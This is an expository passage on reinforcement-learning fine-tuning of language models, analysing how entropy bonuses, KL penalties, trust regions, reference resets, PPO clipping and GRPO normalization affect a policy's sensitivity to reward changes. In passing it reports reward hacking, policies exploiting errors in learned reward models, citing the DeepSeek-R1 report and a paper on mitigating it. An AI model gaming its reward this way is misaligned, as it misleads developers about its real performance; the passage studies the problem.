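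*Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues, 2016) derives the fixed points of training with the naive form when the policy can take any set of probabilities. At a fixed point, the policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q^π(s, a)/α), where Q^π is the ordinary action value, the expected discounted reward from taking action a and then following the same policy π, with no entropy included. Since Q^π depends on π, the policy and its action values determine each other.

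The value of a state is now the average of its action values under the policy, and this average can change by more than the action values do. Raising the better action's value also moves probability toward that action, so with two actions a small increase can raise the average by up to 1.10 times the increase. The first step of Xu's proof therefore fails, and the fixed point need not be unique. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) gave what they believed was the first published example with two fixed points. The example has two states, two actions, γ = 0.98 and a temperature of about 0.06. A standard learning algorithm kept moving between the two fixed points without converging. When they replaced the average with a logarithmic expression like the one in the soft Bellman equation, the fixed point was unique.

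An even simpler case shows how this affects sensitivity. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between stopping, which earns nothing, and continuing, which earns 0.02 and leads back to the same choice, with γ = 0.98 and α = 0.1. If the agent continues with probability 0.63, continuing is worth 0.052, and the softmax of 0 and 0.052 at this temperature gives 0.63 again. If the agent almost always continues, continuing is worth about 1, and the softmax gives 0.99995. Both policies are fixed points, and exact gradient training that starts from an even split converges to 0.63.

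As the reward for continuing rises, the lower fixed point disappears at a reward of about 0.02995. At 0.0299, training from an even split still stops at that fixed point, where the probability of continuing is 0.79, but at 0.0300 the probability rises almost to 1. An arbitrarily small change in reward across the threshold moves the trained policy by about 0.2, so the naive form has no sensitivity constant. When entropy is counted in the return, each reward has one solution and the constant is 250.

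Text generation never returns to an earlier state, because the text only grows, so working backwards from the last token gives a single fixed point even for the naive form. Small reward changes can still grow along the way. Suppose that at each token the policy can stay on a main line or switch to an alternative worth 2.4α less. A small change in the reward at the end of the main line then grows by a factor of 1.10 with each step back, or about 116 over 50 tokens. The example is contrived, but it shows that the naive form lacks the proper form's length-independent bound on this growth.

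### What a uniform reference costs

An entropy bonus treats every token as equally plausible at the start, whereas a pretrained language model already favours sensible ones. Suppose one token out of 50,000 is right, its reward is 1 higher than every other token's, and we want the policy to choose it with probability 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by exp(1/β) under a KL penalty and by exp(1/α) under an entropy bonus.

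Under a uniform reference, the token's odds are 1 to 49,999. Raising them to 9 to 1 requires 1/α = ln(9 × 49,999), or about 13.0, so α is about 0.077 and the sensitivity constant is 6.5. If the reference already gives the token a probability of 0.1, its odds start at 1 to 9 and the required 1/β is ln 81, or about 4.4, so the penalty strength β can be about 0.23 and the sensitivity constant is 2.2. The informed reference therefore gives the same final probability with a sensitivity constant about a third as large.

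The gap widens for whole texts. If only one of roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers earned the reward of 1, an entropy bonus would need an α of about 0.0009 to give it a probability of 0.9, and the constant would be about 540. With a reference that gave that answer a probability of 0.1, a KL penalty could reach the same 0.9 with a constant of 2.2. Most tasks have many acceptable answers, which narrows the gap, but these are still a tiny fraction of all token sequences.

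A uniform reference also makes the result very sensitive to the coefficient itself, as the single-token example shows:

| α or β | Right token's probability, uniform reference | Right token's probability, reference of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.997 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.9996 |
| 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.0006 | 0.76 |

Halving the reward advantage has the same effect as doubling α. With an entropy bonus at α = 0.06, reducing the advantage from 1 to 0.5 lowers the right token's probability from 0.997 to 0.08.

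### Entropy collapse and the temperature in practice

When developers train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the models' entropy often falls to a very low level. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes this entropy collapse as probability concentrating on a limited set of tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports one run of a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. It attributes the fall to a feedback loop in which training concentrates probability on the choices that earn reward, so the policy explores less, which concentrates probability further.

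*Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on a reasoning model, describes adding an entropy bonus to the loss, with effects that varied widely between datasets. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics alone, entropy fell despite the bonus, but the same coefficient made entropy explode when the training data included both mathematics and code. One possible reason, based on the table, is that a coefficient that suits one typical reward advantage can be far too strong for a smaller one.

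Longer outputs may make this worse. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) argues that an entropy bonus that is harmless for short outputs directs more and more exploration to irrelevant tokens when outputs run to thousands of tokens. The entropy gradient keeps raising a vast number of near-zero probabilities, and in one of the paper's training runs the policy degraded to the uniform distribution.

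The best evidence for a fixed bonus comes from the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). In preliminary experiments, a coefficient of 0.005 prevented collapse more effectively than 0.001 and gave better test results. If those coefficients were true temperatures for rewards on a scale of 0 to 1, the one-step constants would be 100 and 500, respectively. A bonus can therefore be strong enough to help exploration and still let the policy respond very sharply to reward changes.

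Other reviews are mixed on entropy bonuses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites strong results both with and without them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that adding an entropy bonus to the loss with a fixed coefficient is not enough to prevent collapse, and *STARE* (2026) adds that sampling at a higher temperature only delays it.

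A collapse in entropy does not by itself prove that a policy has become more sensitive to reward changes. At the exact optimum, the constant depends on α. Entropy can also be low because one token is much better than the rest, in which case a tiny reward change moves the policy less. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) similarly warns that average token entropy cannot distinguish removing errors from losing good alternative solutions. In its comparison, one of the methods with the lowest final entropy had one of the highest accuracies.

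A better reason to doubt that α controls the policy is that entropy also depends on training details that would not affect the exact optimum for a given α. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* identifies two of them, the clipping threshold and the use of data from older policies. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a third, numerical precision.

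Some developers vary the coefficient instead. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes a scheme that adjusts it to keep entropy near a target, and *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) reports that automatic tuning of α is common in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. These methods can keep a policy random, but they lack the fixed temperature that the theorem requires.

Suppose responses A and B have rewards of 1.001 and 1, and a controller holds the entropy at 0.5 nats. The policy must then give A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, which requires an α of about 0.0007. If refitting swaps the two rewards, the probabilities swap too, so A's probability falls by 0.6 when each reward changes by only 0.001. With a smaller difference between the rewards, the controller would set a smaller α and the probabilities would change just as much, so the policy again jumps at a tie. Sharing one α across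 many prompts reduces this effect, because a single near-tie no longer determines α. But if refitting shrinks the reward differences on most prompts, the controller still lowers α to hold the target entropy, and the constant 1/(2α) rises.

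## Trust regions, moving references and fixed KL budgets

A controller that holds entropy at a target keeps the policy random but gives up the sensitivity constant. Something similar happens with KL divergence, which developers use to limit three different things:

- A fixed penalty toward a fixed reference limits the rate at which the policy responds to reward. A reward change of Δ moves the optimum by at most Δ/(2β).
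- A trust region limits the size of one update, measured from the policy just before it.
- A KL budget limits the total distance from the reference.

The formulas look alike, partly because training often keeps two earlier policies in memory, the reference and an "old" policy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* explains that the old policy changes as training proceeds. Over a long run, a penalty toward the reference has very different effects from a penalty toward the old policy.

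### What a trust region limits

Each update relies on responses that the old policy produced, so the estimate of how much a new policy would gain is reliable only close to the old one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, made this precise. They proved that a new policy's expected return is at least the estimate minus C times the largest KL divergence between the two policies at any state, where

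C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest advantage, the most by which any action's value differs from the policy's average at the same state. Maximizing this lower bound at every update guarantees that the true return never falls, and amounts to applying a KL penalty of strength C toward the old policy. But with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, which makes the steps very small.

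Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) replaces the penalty with a hard limit δ on KL(π_old ‖ π_new), averaged over states. All the paper's experiments with simulated robots used δ = 0.01. TRPO solved all four control tasks. A similar algorithm with a fixed penalty coefficient did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward, even with a tuned step size. This is a good reason for developers to prefer a limit to a penalty.

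Under a fixed KL limit δ, however, the policy does not respond smoothly to reward changes. Suppose the old policy splits evenly between responses A and B. With δ = 0.01, the best permitted update raises the probability of A to 0.57 if A has the higher reward and lowers it to 0.43 if B does. The size of the reward gap makes no difference, because even a tiny advantage makes the largest permitted update the best one. A reward change that reverses a near-tie therefore shifts A's probability after a single update by 0.14, however small the change is. With a KL penalty instead of a limit, the shift would shrink in proportion to the reward change.

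Averaging over states loosens the limit further. If 100 states are equally common and the policy changes at only one of them, the divergence at that state can reach 1 nat while the average is only 0.01. That is enough to raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.965 in one update. Schulman and colleagues also tried limiting the largest divergence at any state, but this was practical only on the simplest task, where learning was somewhat slower.

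Rare responses have more room to grow in relative terms. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, give an equation for the largest factor by which one action's probability can rise within a KL limit. At δ = 0.01, an action with probability 0.5 can become at most 1.14 times as likely, but one with probability 0.001 can become about 13.5 times as likely. (Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, limits such ratios directly by clipping them, which, as Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out, does not define a formal trust region.)

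None of this limits where the policy ends up, because the trust region moves with it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) aptly calls δ the step size. From an even split, ten updates of the largest permitted size raise A's probability to about 0.99.

### How small steps add up

A penalty toward the previous policy is easier to analyse than a hard limit. Schulman and colleagues compare it to proximal methods in optimization, which take repeated steps and charge each one for the distance it covers. Treat a whole response as a single choice, and let λ be the strength of the penalty toward the previous policy π_t. Each step maximizes

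Σ π(y) r(y) − λ KL(π ‖ π_t)

This is the objective of the KL-regularized optimum with π_t as the reference, so the same closed form applies:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(r(y)/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", with the probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The divergence here averages under the new policy, whereas TRPO's averages under the old one. For small steps, the two penalties have nearly the same effect, since both multiply each probability by about 1 + (r(y) − average reward)/λ. The improvement guarantee also holds with either divergence. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies a trust region to language models, notes that Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance using the KL divergence in either direction.

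After T steps on the same reward, the factors multiply:

π_T(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(T r(y)/λ)

After T steps, the policy is the optimum for a KL penalty of strength λ/T toward the starting policy. Its sensitivity constant is T/(2λ), which grows without limit as training continues. With λ = 10, the constant is 0.05 after one step and 50 after 1,000 steps.

The same growth occurs when the rewards are nearly tied. If A's reward exceeds B's by 0.001 and the policy starts from an even split, the first step at λ = 10 adds only 0.000025 to A's probability. After 1,000 steps A has 0.525, and after 100,000 steps it has 0.99995. If B had the higher reward by the same amount, A would have 0.00005 instead, so many small steps bring back the jump at a tie.

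If the reward changes during training, the exponent becomes the sum of the rewards used at each step, divided by λ. Changing the reward at one step by at most Δ moves the final policy by at most Δ/(2λ), but making the same change at all T steps can move it T times as far. Proximal steps therefore reduce the effect of errors that vary between updates, but they accumulate an error that persists.

This matters for training runs that have dropped the penalty toward a fixed reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two families of language models, as examples. Without that penalty, only the end of training limits how large the constant in the proximal formula can grow. The concern is smaller when the reward is a fixed rule, such as a check of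 a mathematical answer, because nobody refits it.

### Adding a fixed penalty

Now keep a penalty of strength β toward the fixed reference as well. Each step maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ KL(π ‖ π_t)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted average of logarithms, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

ln π_{t+1}(y) = [β ln π_ref(y) + λ ln π_t(y) + r(y)]/(λ + β) + constant

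Suppose training starts at the reference policy π_ref, and after t steps the policy is π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(η_t r(y)). The inverse temperature η_t measures how strongly the reward r has reshaped the reference.

1. Substituting this form into the equation gives η_{t+1} = (λη_t + 1)/(λ + β), with η_0 = 0.
2. The inverse temperature stops changing when it equals 1/β, which is its value at the KL-regularized optimum.
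3. Subtracting 1/β from both sides shows that each step multiplies the remaining gap by λ/(λ + β).

After T steps, therefore,

η_T = (1/β)(1 − (λ/(λ + β))^T)

and the sensitivity constant is half of this. The constant now has a ceiling of 1/(2β). The penalty λ affects only how quickly the policy approaches that ceiling. The table gives the constant for λ = 10.

| Steps T | No fixed penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.0001 |
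|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.15 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.0 | 49.8 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5.0 | 476 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5.0 | 5,000 |

With β = 0.1, the gap to the ceiling halves about every 70 steps, so training effectively reaches the ceiling within 1,000 steps. With β = 0.0001, the strength that Wolf and colleagues used, the penalty has almost no effect in the first 1,000 steps. The constant is then far below the exact optimum's 5,000, but only because training stopped early, and longer training or larger steps would raise it.

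The fixed penalty also makes the influence of earlier rewards on the policy fade. The influence of a reward used s steps before the end is multiplied by (λ/(λ + β))^s. At λ = 10 and β = 0.1, this leaves 37% after 100 steps and 0.005% after 1,000. The influence of the starting policy fades at the same rate, so a long enough round of training ends at almost the same policy whether it starts from the previous round's policy or from the reference.

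### Moving the reference

The ceiling depends on the reference staying fixed. Lambert notes that the reference can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Some developers repeatedly replace the reference with the latest policy.

Suppose the reference is reset to the trained policy after each round, and every round reaches its optimum. The first round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), and the second multiplies the result by the same factor. As Ackermann and colleagues derive, k rounds on the same reward give the optimum of a single run with penalty strength β/k. The sensitivity constant is therefore k/(2β). This calculation matches the proximal one, with a round of training in place of a step and β in place of λ.

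Published recipes reset the reference at quite different intervals. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers of the reasoning model of that name trained its R1-Zero version with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 intervals. The developers explained that the policy can move far from the initial reference over thousands of steps, and that they wanted to balance exploration against stability.

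If each interval had reached its optimum, the constant would have risen from 500 after the first interval to 13,000 after the last. These are upper estimates, since 400 steps with such a weak penalty may fall well short of the optimum. R1-Zero's rewards also came from fixed rules, so there was no refitting loop to destabilize. For the later R1 model, the developers used learned reward models, but only in the final 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage. They had found that longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward.

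NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes resets without a fixed schedule. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs with β = 0.0001, and reset the reference and the optimizer state when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The recipe includes at least three such resets. They were used because the KL term came to dominate the loss and shrank the updates. For limiting sensitivity to reward, though, shrinking updates are the intended effect of the penalty, because the policy stops changing as it reaches its optimum.

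At that strength, the ceiling is 5,000 for one round and 20,000 for four. Resetting in response to validation scores may add further instability, because a small change in reward could change whether a reset happens, and one extra round can change the final policy a great deal.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence between resets and a weaker penalty. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. One version had β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps, and the other had β = 0.06 and no resets. Five rounds of the first version have the same exact optimum and the same constant, 8.3, as the second.

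By about step 1,200, the two versions had similar scores from the reward model used in training, as the formula predicts. But the larger model, used as a proxy for human judgement, gave the version with resets significantly higher scores. Lowering β to β/i in round i while keeping the reference fixed also did worse than resets, although both methods have the same optimum in each round.

Resets raised the policy's win rate against human-written summaries for three of four models, for example from 62.2% to 78.1% for the 1-billion-parameter model. For the fourth, the rate barely changed, at 82.0% compared with 82.5%. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to the path that training takes. In their runs, long rounds ended in flatter regions, where small changes to the policy's parameters reduced reward only slightly and the reward model was more accurate.

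Resets can therefore be worthwhile even though they make the exact optimum more sensitive. However, the experiment used a single fixed reward model, so it measured the policy's quality, not its response to a refit. If developers also refit the reward between resets, the exponent becomes the sum of all the reward models so far, divided by β, and the latest refit moves the policy by at most Δ/(2β).

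### A hard limit on total distance

A KL budget keeps the reference fixed and requires KL(π ‖ π_ref) to be at most δ, with no penalty inside that limit. It does bound how far apart two trained policies can be. By Pinsker's inequality, each lies within √(δ/2) of the reference in total variation, so by the triangle inequality they lie within twice that distance of each other:

total variation distance ≤ √(2δ)

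The bound holds for any two rewards, however different. A small budget therefore keeps a refitting loop's policies close together even if the loop never settles, but the budget has to be very small. Keeping all permitted policies within 0.01 of one another under this bound requires δ = 0.00005 nats. At δ = 0.5 the bound reaches 1 and is uninformative. With a uniform reference over two responses, A and B, a budget of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, already permits one policy that always picks A and another that always picks B.

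The budget also does not limit the rate of response. If the reference is uniform, δ = 0.02, and A's reward exceeds B's by 0.001, the best permitted policy gives A a probability of 0.6, the most the budget allows. If refitting then lowers A's reward by 0.001 and raises B's by the same amount, B leads by 0.001 and the best policy gives A a probability of 0.4. Here Δ is 0.001 and the policy moves by 0.2. A much smaller reversal would move the policy just as far, as is also true of a policy that maximizes reward alone.

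No choice of δ avoids this, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which permitted policy earns the most. If a sensitivity constant existed, it would limit the distance between the best policies for any two rewards to a fixed multiple of Δ. But when two rewards have different best policies, dividing both rewards by a large enough number makes that limit smaller than the actual distance between the policies, which stays the same. The same argument applies to TRPO's limit on a single update.

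When the responses aren't tied, a policy can be less sensitive to reward changes under a KL budget than under a KL penalty. If A's advantage falls from 1 to 0.9, the policy under the budget still gives A a probability of 0.6, because A is still better and the limit has not changed. A fixed penalty with β = 2.47, which also gives 0.6 at an advantage of 1, would lower A's probability to 0.59. With two responses and a fixed budget, the policy changes only when the better response changes.

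### Penalties that adapt to a KL target

Developers can also reach a chosen KL divergence by adjusting the penalty during training. A controller raises β when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers β when it is below. Each update uses an ordinary KL penalty, so the constant 1/(2β) may seem to still apply.

It applies only while β stays put. For A to have a probability of 0.6 under a uniform reference, the reward gap divided by β must equal ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. A gap of 1 therefore requires β = 2.47, and a gap of 0.001 requires β = 0.00247. More generally, when the target δ is small, the divergence is about σ²/(2β²), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference. The controller therefore settles at about

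β = σ/√(2δ)

As the spread of the rewards shrinks, the penalty weakens in proportion, so it is weak when a small error can change their order. Once the controller has settled, the policy is the same as under a hard budget, including the jump at a tie. As with the entropy controller, sharing one β across many prompts reduces the problem but does not remove it.

A slow controller delays the problem. Suppose refitting shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.001 while β is still 2.47. The optimal probability of A falls to 0.5001, the divergence drops almost to zero, and the controller starts to lower β. If it cuts β by 10% at a time, it needs 66 cuts to bring the probability back to 0.6. If the gap reversed early in that process, the policy would barely change, but a reversal at the end would lower the probability of A by 0.2.

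Setting a minimum value for β restores the guarantee. Suppose a fixed penalty of strength β is combined with a hard budget. Any mixture of two policies that respect the budget also respects it, so the permitted policies form a convex set. Any other permitted policy π′ then falls short of the best one, π, by at least β KL(π′ ‖ π), and the earlier proof from strong convexity applies unchanged. The sensitivity constant is at most 1/(2β), whether or not the budget is fully used. A controller that can raise the penalty above this minimum, but never lower it below, settles at the same policy.

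With a floor of 0.1 in the two-response example, a gap of 0.001 gives A a probability of 0.5025. Reversing the gap lowers it to 0.4975, a change of 0.005, whereas the budget alone allowed a change of 0.2. When the gap is 1, the floor alone would let A's probability rise to 0.99995, but the budget still holds it at 0.6. The drawback is that the policy stays well short of its KL target whenever the rewards are close together.

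## PPO clipping and normalized rewards

A minimum KL penalty puts a fixed bound on how sharply the policy responds to reward changes, but many training runs rely mainly on PPO's clipping instead. PPO clips the ratio between new and old probabilities, which is simpler than enforcing a KL limit but provides no such bound. Many developers also divide rewards by their standard deviation, which removes the bound that a KL penalty would otherwise provide.

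### The clipped objective, case by case

PPO samples a batch of actions from the old policy and usually takes several gradient steps on it. For each sampled action, let ρ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Let Â be its estimated advantage, the amount by which it did better than the policy's average. The objective is the average over the batch of

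min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â)

Here ε is the clip width, often 0.2, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. The table gives the value for one action at ε = 0.2 and the direction in which the value's gradient pushes the action's probability.

| Advantage | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7, up | 1, up | 1.2, no push |
| −1 | −0.8, no push | −1, down | −1.3, down |

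The gradient vanishes when a good action's probability has already risen by more than 20% or a bad one's has already fallen by more than 20%. If the policy has moved the wrong way, the gradient still corrects it, because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. With the clipped term alone, a good action whose probability ratio had fallen to 0.7 would have no gradient to raise it again. Wang, He and colleagues trained a version without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), and it failed on all their simulated-robot tasks.

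Outside the clip range, the objective is flat, so the gradient doesn't move the policy back into the range. Suppose the old policy splits evenly between responses A and B, A is better, and one large gradient step raises A's probability to 0.95. A's ratio is now 1.9, so the gradient is zero and the policy stays at 0.95. The clip could not have prevented that step either. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) points out that the clip never acts on the first gradient step after sampling, when every ratio is still 1. So with one step per batch, the clip has no effect unless the sampling and training software compute different probabilities.

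A ratio can also keep moving outward after its own gradient has vanished, because all actions share the network's parameters and gradients from other samples can still move it. Wang and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, this happens whenever the gradient of the whole objective points partly in the direction that moves the ratio outward. In a count of a million samples, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

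### What the clip would guarantee

If the clip did keep ratios in range, it would limit total variation. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, start from the identity

total variation distance = ½ × average of |ρ − 1| under the old policy

If every ratio lies within 1 ± ε, one update can move the policy by at most ε/2, or 0.1 at ε = 0.2. Moving A from 0.5 to 0.6 reaches this limit. If every ratio lies between 1 − a and 1 + b, the limit is ab/(a + b), because the total probability gained by some actions must equal the total lost by others.

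The condition covers every action, but the clip acts only on sampled ones. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. If the new probabilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the sampled ratio is 1, but the total variation distance is 0.3 and the KL divergence of the old policy from the new one is infinite. Wang and colleagues prove that this divergence has no upper limit when there are at least three actions and only the sampled action's ratio is required to stay in range.

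Such cases are likely in language models because one token often has almost all the probability. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, inside the usual range, although 0.19 of the probability has moved. This is consistent with the limit of 0.1 because the other tokens have together risen from 0.01 to 0.20, a ratio of 20, which is far outside that range. However, a batch will rarely contain those tokens.

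Even when every ratio stays in range, the clip, like a trust region, limits the size of one update but not how sharply the policy responds to reward changes. If A and B each start with probability 0.5 and A is slightly better, the clipped objective at ε = 0.2 is at its maximum when A's probability is anywhere from 0.6 to 1, so it doesn't determine which of these values the policy should take. If refitting then makes B slightly better, the objective is at its maximum when A's probability is anywhere from 0 to 0.4, so that probability falls by at least 0.2 and possibly by 1.

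The limit also moves with the policy, so changes can compound across updates. If a response's probability rises by a ratio of 1.2 in each of 100 updates, it grows by a factor of about 83 million, enough to take it from one in 100 million to 0.83.

### Ratios measured on simulated robots

Wang and colleagues measured the ratios while training PPO with ε = 0.2 on six simulated-robot tasks, using ten random seeds for each. The largest ratio exceeded 4 on every task, although the clip range ended at 1.2. On three tasks, more than 30% of the sampled ratios were outside the clip range at the end of an update.

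The clip still restrained the policy. Widening it to ε = 0.6 or removing it produced much larger ratios and KL divergences, and the policy failed on all tasks. Another version actually pulls the policy toward the old one by penalizing the KL divergence once it exceeds a threshold. Its average reward late in training was higher than the standard clip's, by 25% on the walking task and 15% on the hopping task.

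Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, found an even wider range of ratios on a simulated four-legged robot. With ε = 0.1, the best-performing setting, ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48, and they grew further with more passes over each batch. If all ratios lay in that range, total variation could reach 0.77, so the bound is almost useless. The actual total variation may have been much smaller, because an action whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.0045 has a ratio of 4.5 even though its probability changes by only 0.0035.

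The average deviation is more informative than the extremes, and Sun and colleagues replaced the clip with a limit on it. Their method stops reusing a batch once the average of |ρ − 1| exceeds 0.25, which by the identity corresponds to an average total variation of 0.125. It outperformed PPO by a wide margin on four of the robot tasks.

Garg and colleagues showed that small steps can largely replace clipping as a limit on how far the policy moves in each update. They removed PPO's clipping and lowered the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00008. On eight tasks, the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed in a range similar to PPO's for up to 30 passes over each batch, but beyond that successive policies often diverged. Rewards had already deteriorated at 20 and 30 passes, so a small average divergence was not enough for good training. Garg and colleagues concluded that clipping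 helps mainly by discarding extreme gradients. When they replaced clipping with an averaging method that resists outliers, training came close to PPO's performance on seven tasks.

### Clipping in language-model training

Language models have large vocabularies, and a limit on ratios most restricts the many tokens that are very unlikely at any given point. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100 and triggers the clip, although it has gained less than 0.001 in probability. *Clip-Higher*, a common remedy, raises the upper limit, typically giving a range of 0.8 to 1.28, so that promising rare tokens can grow faster. If every ratio stayed in that range, one update could change the policy by up to 0.117 in total variation, instead of 0.1. Over 100 updates, however, the largest factor by which a token's probability could grow would rise from 80 million to about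 50 billion.

Qi and colleagues tested whether these limits matter by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and removing the clip only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. The model learned considerably faster. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but sped up learning little, while removing only the lower limit sped up early learning until entropy collapsed. Removing both limits worked best. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also finds that clipping disproportionately affects unlikely tokens. It replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty on the ratio's deviation from 1, which allows large ratios but pulls them back toward 1.

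Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which keeps the form of the clip but changes what triggers it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the clip as a mask that sets a token's gradient to zero when its ratio is out of range and the update would push the ratio further out. DPPO applies the mask when an estimate of total variation or KL divergence is too large. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. By this measure, the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 counts as 0.19, and the rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 counts as only about 0.001.

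In a test on 1,460 mathematics problems that the initial model could already solve, DPPO trained stably, while methods with no such limit collapsed. Training also stayed stable with a much weaker mask that blocked only updates penalizing a token whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. These updates made up at most 0.5% of the total, so a few very large shifts seem to have caused the collapse.

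Qi and colleagues also trained two models against a learned reward model, a setup closer to a refitting loop. DPPO raised the learned reward faster and further than the ratio clip did. This shows better optimization but is little evidence of stability under refitting, since they never refitted the reward model.

DPPO also keeps some of the clip's weaknesses. Zeroing a gradient does not pull the policy back. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) adds that such methods still use the sampled token's ratio to judge whether an update would move the policy further away, even though they measure distance differently.

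Limits on single tokens also do little to limit how much the probability of a whole response changes. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more likely, every ratio is well inside the clipping range, but the whole response becomes about 145 times as likely. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate how this affects the guarantee that an update improves the policy. If the largest possible reward is 1, responses are 4,096 tokens long and the KL divergence at each token is at most 0.0001, the classical bound on the error in the estimated improvement is 1,677. Their own bounds reduce this to 4.1 under favourable assumptions, which is still about four times the largest possible reward.

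This method discards a whole response if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. It kept an 8-billion-parameter model stable on mathematics problems, whereas PPO's clip made training less stable than using no clip. The unclipped case in the table's lower right corner may explain this. If the sampling software gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. With a negative advantage, the clip does not apply, and the gradient is 900 times its normal size. However, the method is more likely to discard longer responses, because they have more tokens that can exceed the threshold.

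### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

All these methods need an estimate of the advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), widely used for language models, samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes

Â = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are 1 and −1. If the rewards are 1.001 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.0005, and the advantages are again 1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in groups of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the reward gap.

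Dividing rewards by their standard deviation σ weakens a KL penalty on prompts whose rewards are close together. If the penalty coefficient stays at β, the optimum is the same as with the original rewards and a coefficient of βσ. For a fixed σ, the sensitivity constant is therefore 1/(2βσ). At β = 0.1, it is 10 when σ is 0.5 and 10,000 when σ is 0.0005. Since σ can be arbitrarily small, no single constant holds for all rewards.

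In GRPO, σ also depends on the policy, because the policy generates the group. The result is still exact when there are only two possible responses and each group contains two samples. Let p be the probability of A, the better response.

1. The two samples differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Their advantages are then 1 and −1, and the average push on A's log-odds is 1/2. If the samples are the same, there is no push.
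2. The expected push is therefore p(1 − p).
3. Ordinary training on the expected reward, with a gap of g between the two rewards, gives a push of p(1 − p)g. GRPO therefore treats every gap as a gap of 1.

With normalized rewards, β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, the KL-regularized optimum gives A a probability of 0.99995 whether its reward is higher than B's by 1 or by 0.001. If A leads by 0.001 and refitting then moves each reward by 0.001 in B's favor, B leads by 0.001 and A's probability falls to 0.00005. Without the division used to normalize the rewards, A's probability would fall only from 0.5025 to 0.4975.

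Larger groups exaggerate small reward gaps even more. In groups of 16, any gap counts as about 1.9 when the policy is evenly split and nearly 3.9 when it almost always gives the same response. Adding a small number to the divisor, as is commonly done to avoid dividing by zero, removes the jump, but small gaps are still exaggerated. With 0.0001 added, groups of two and β = 0.1, the two-response constant is 25,000.

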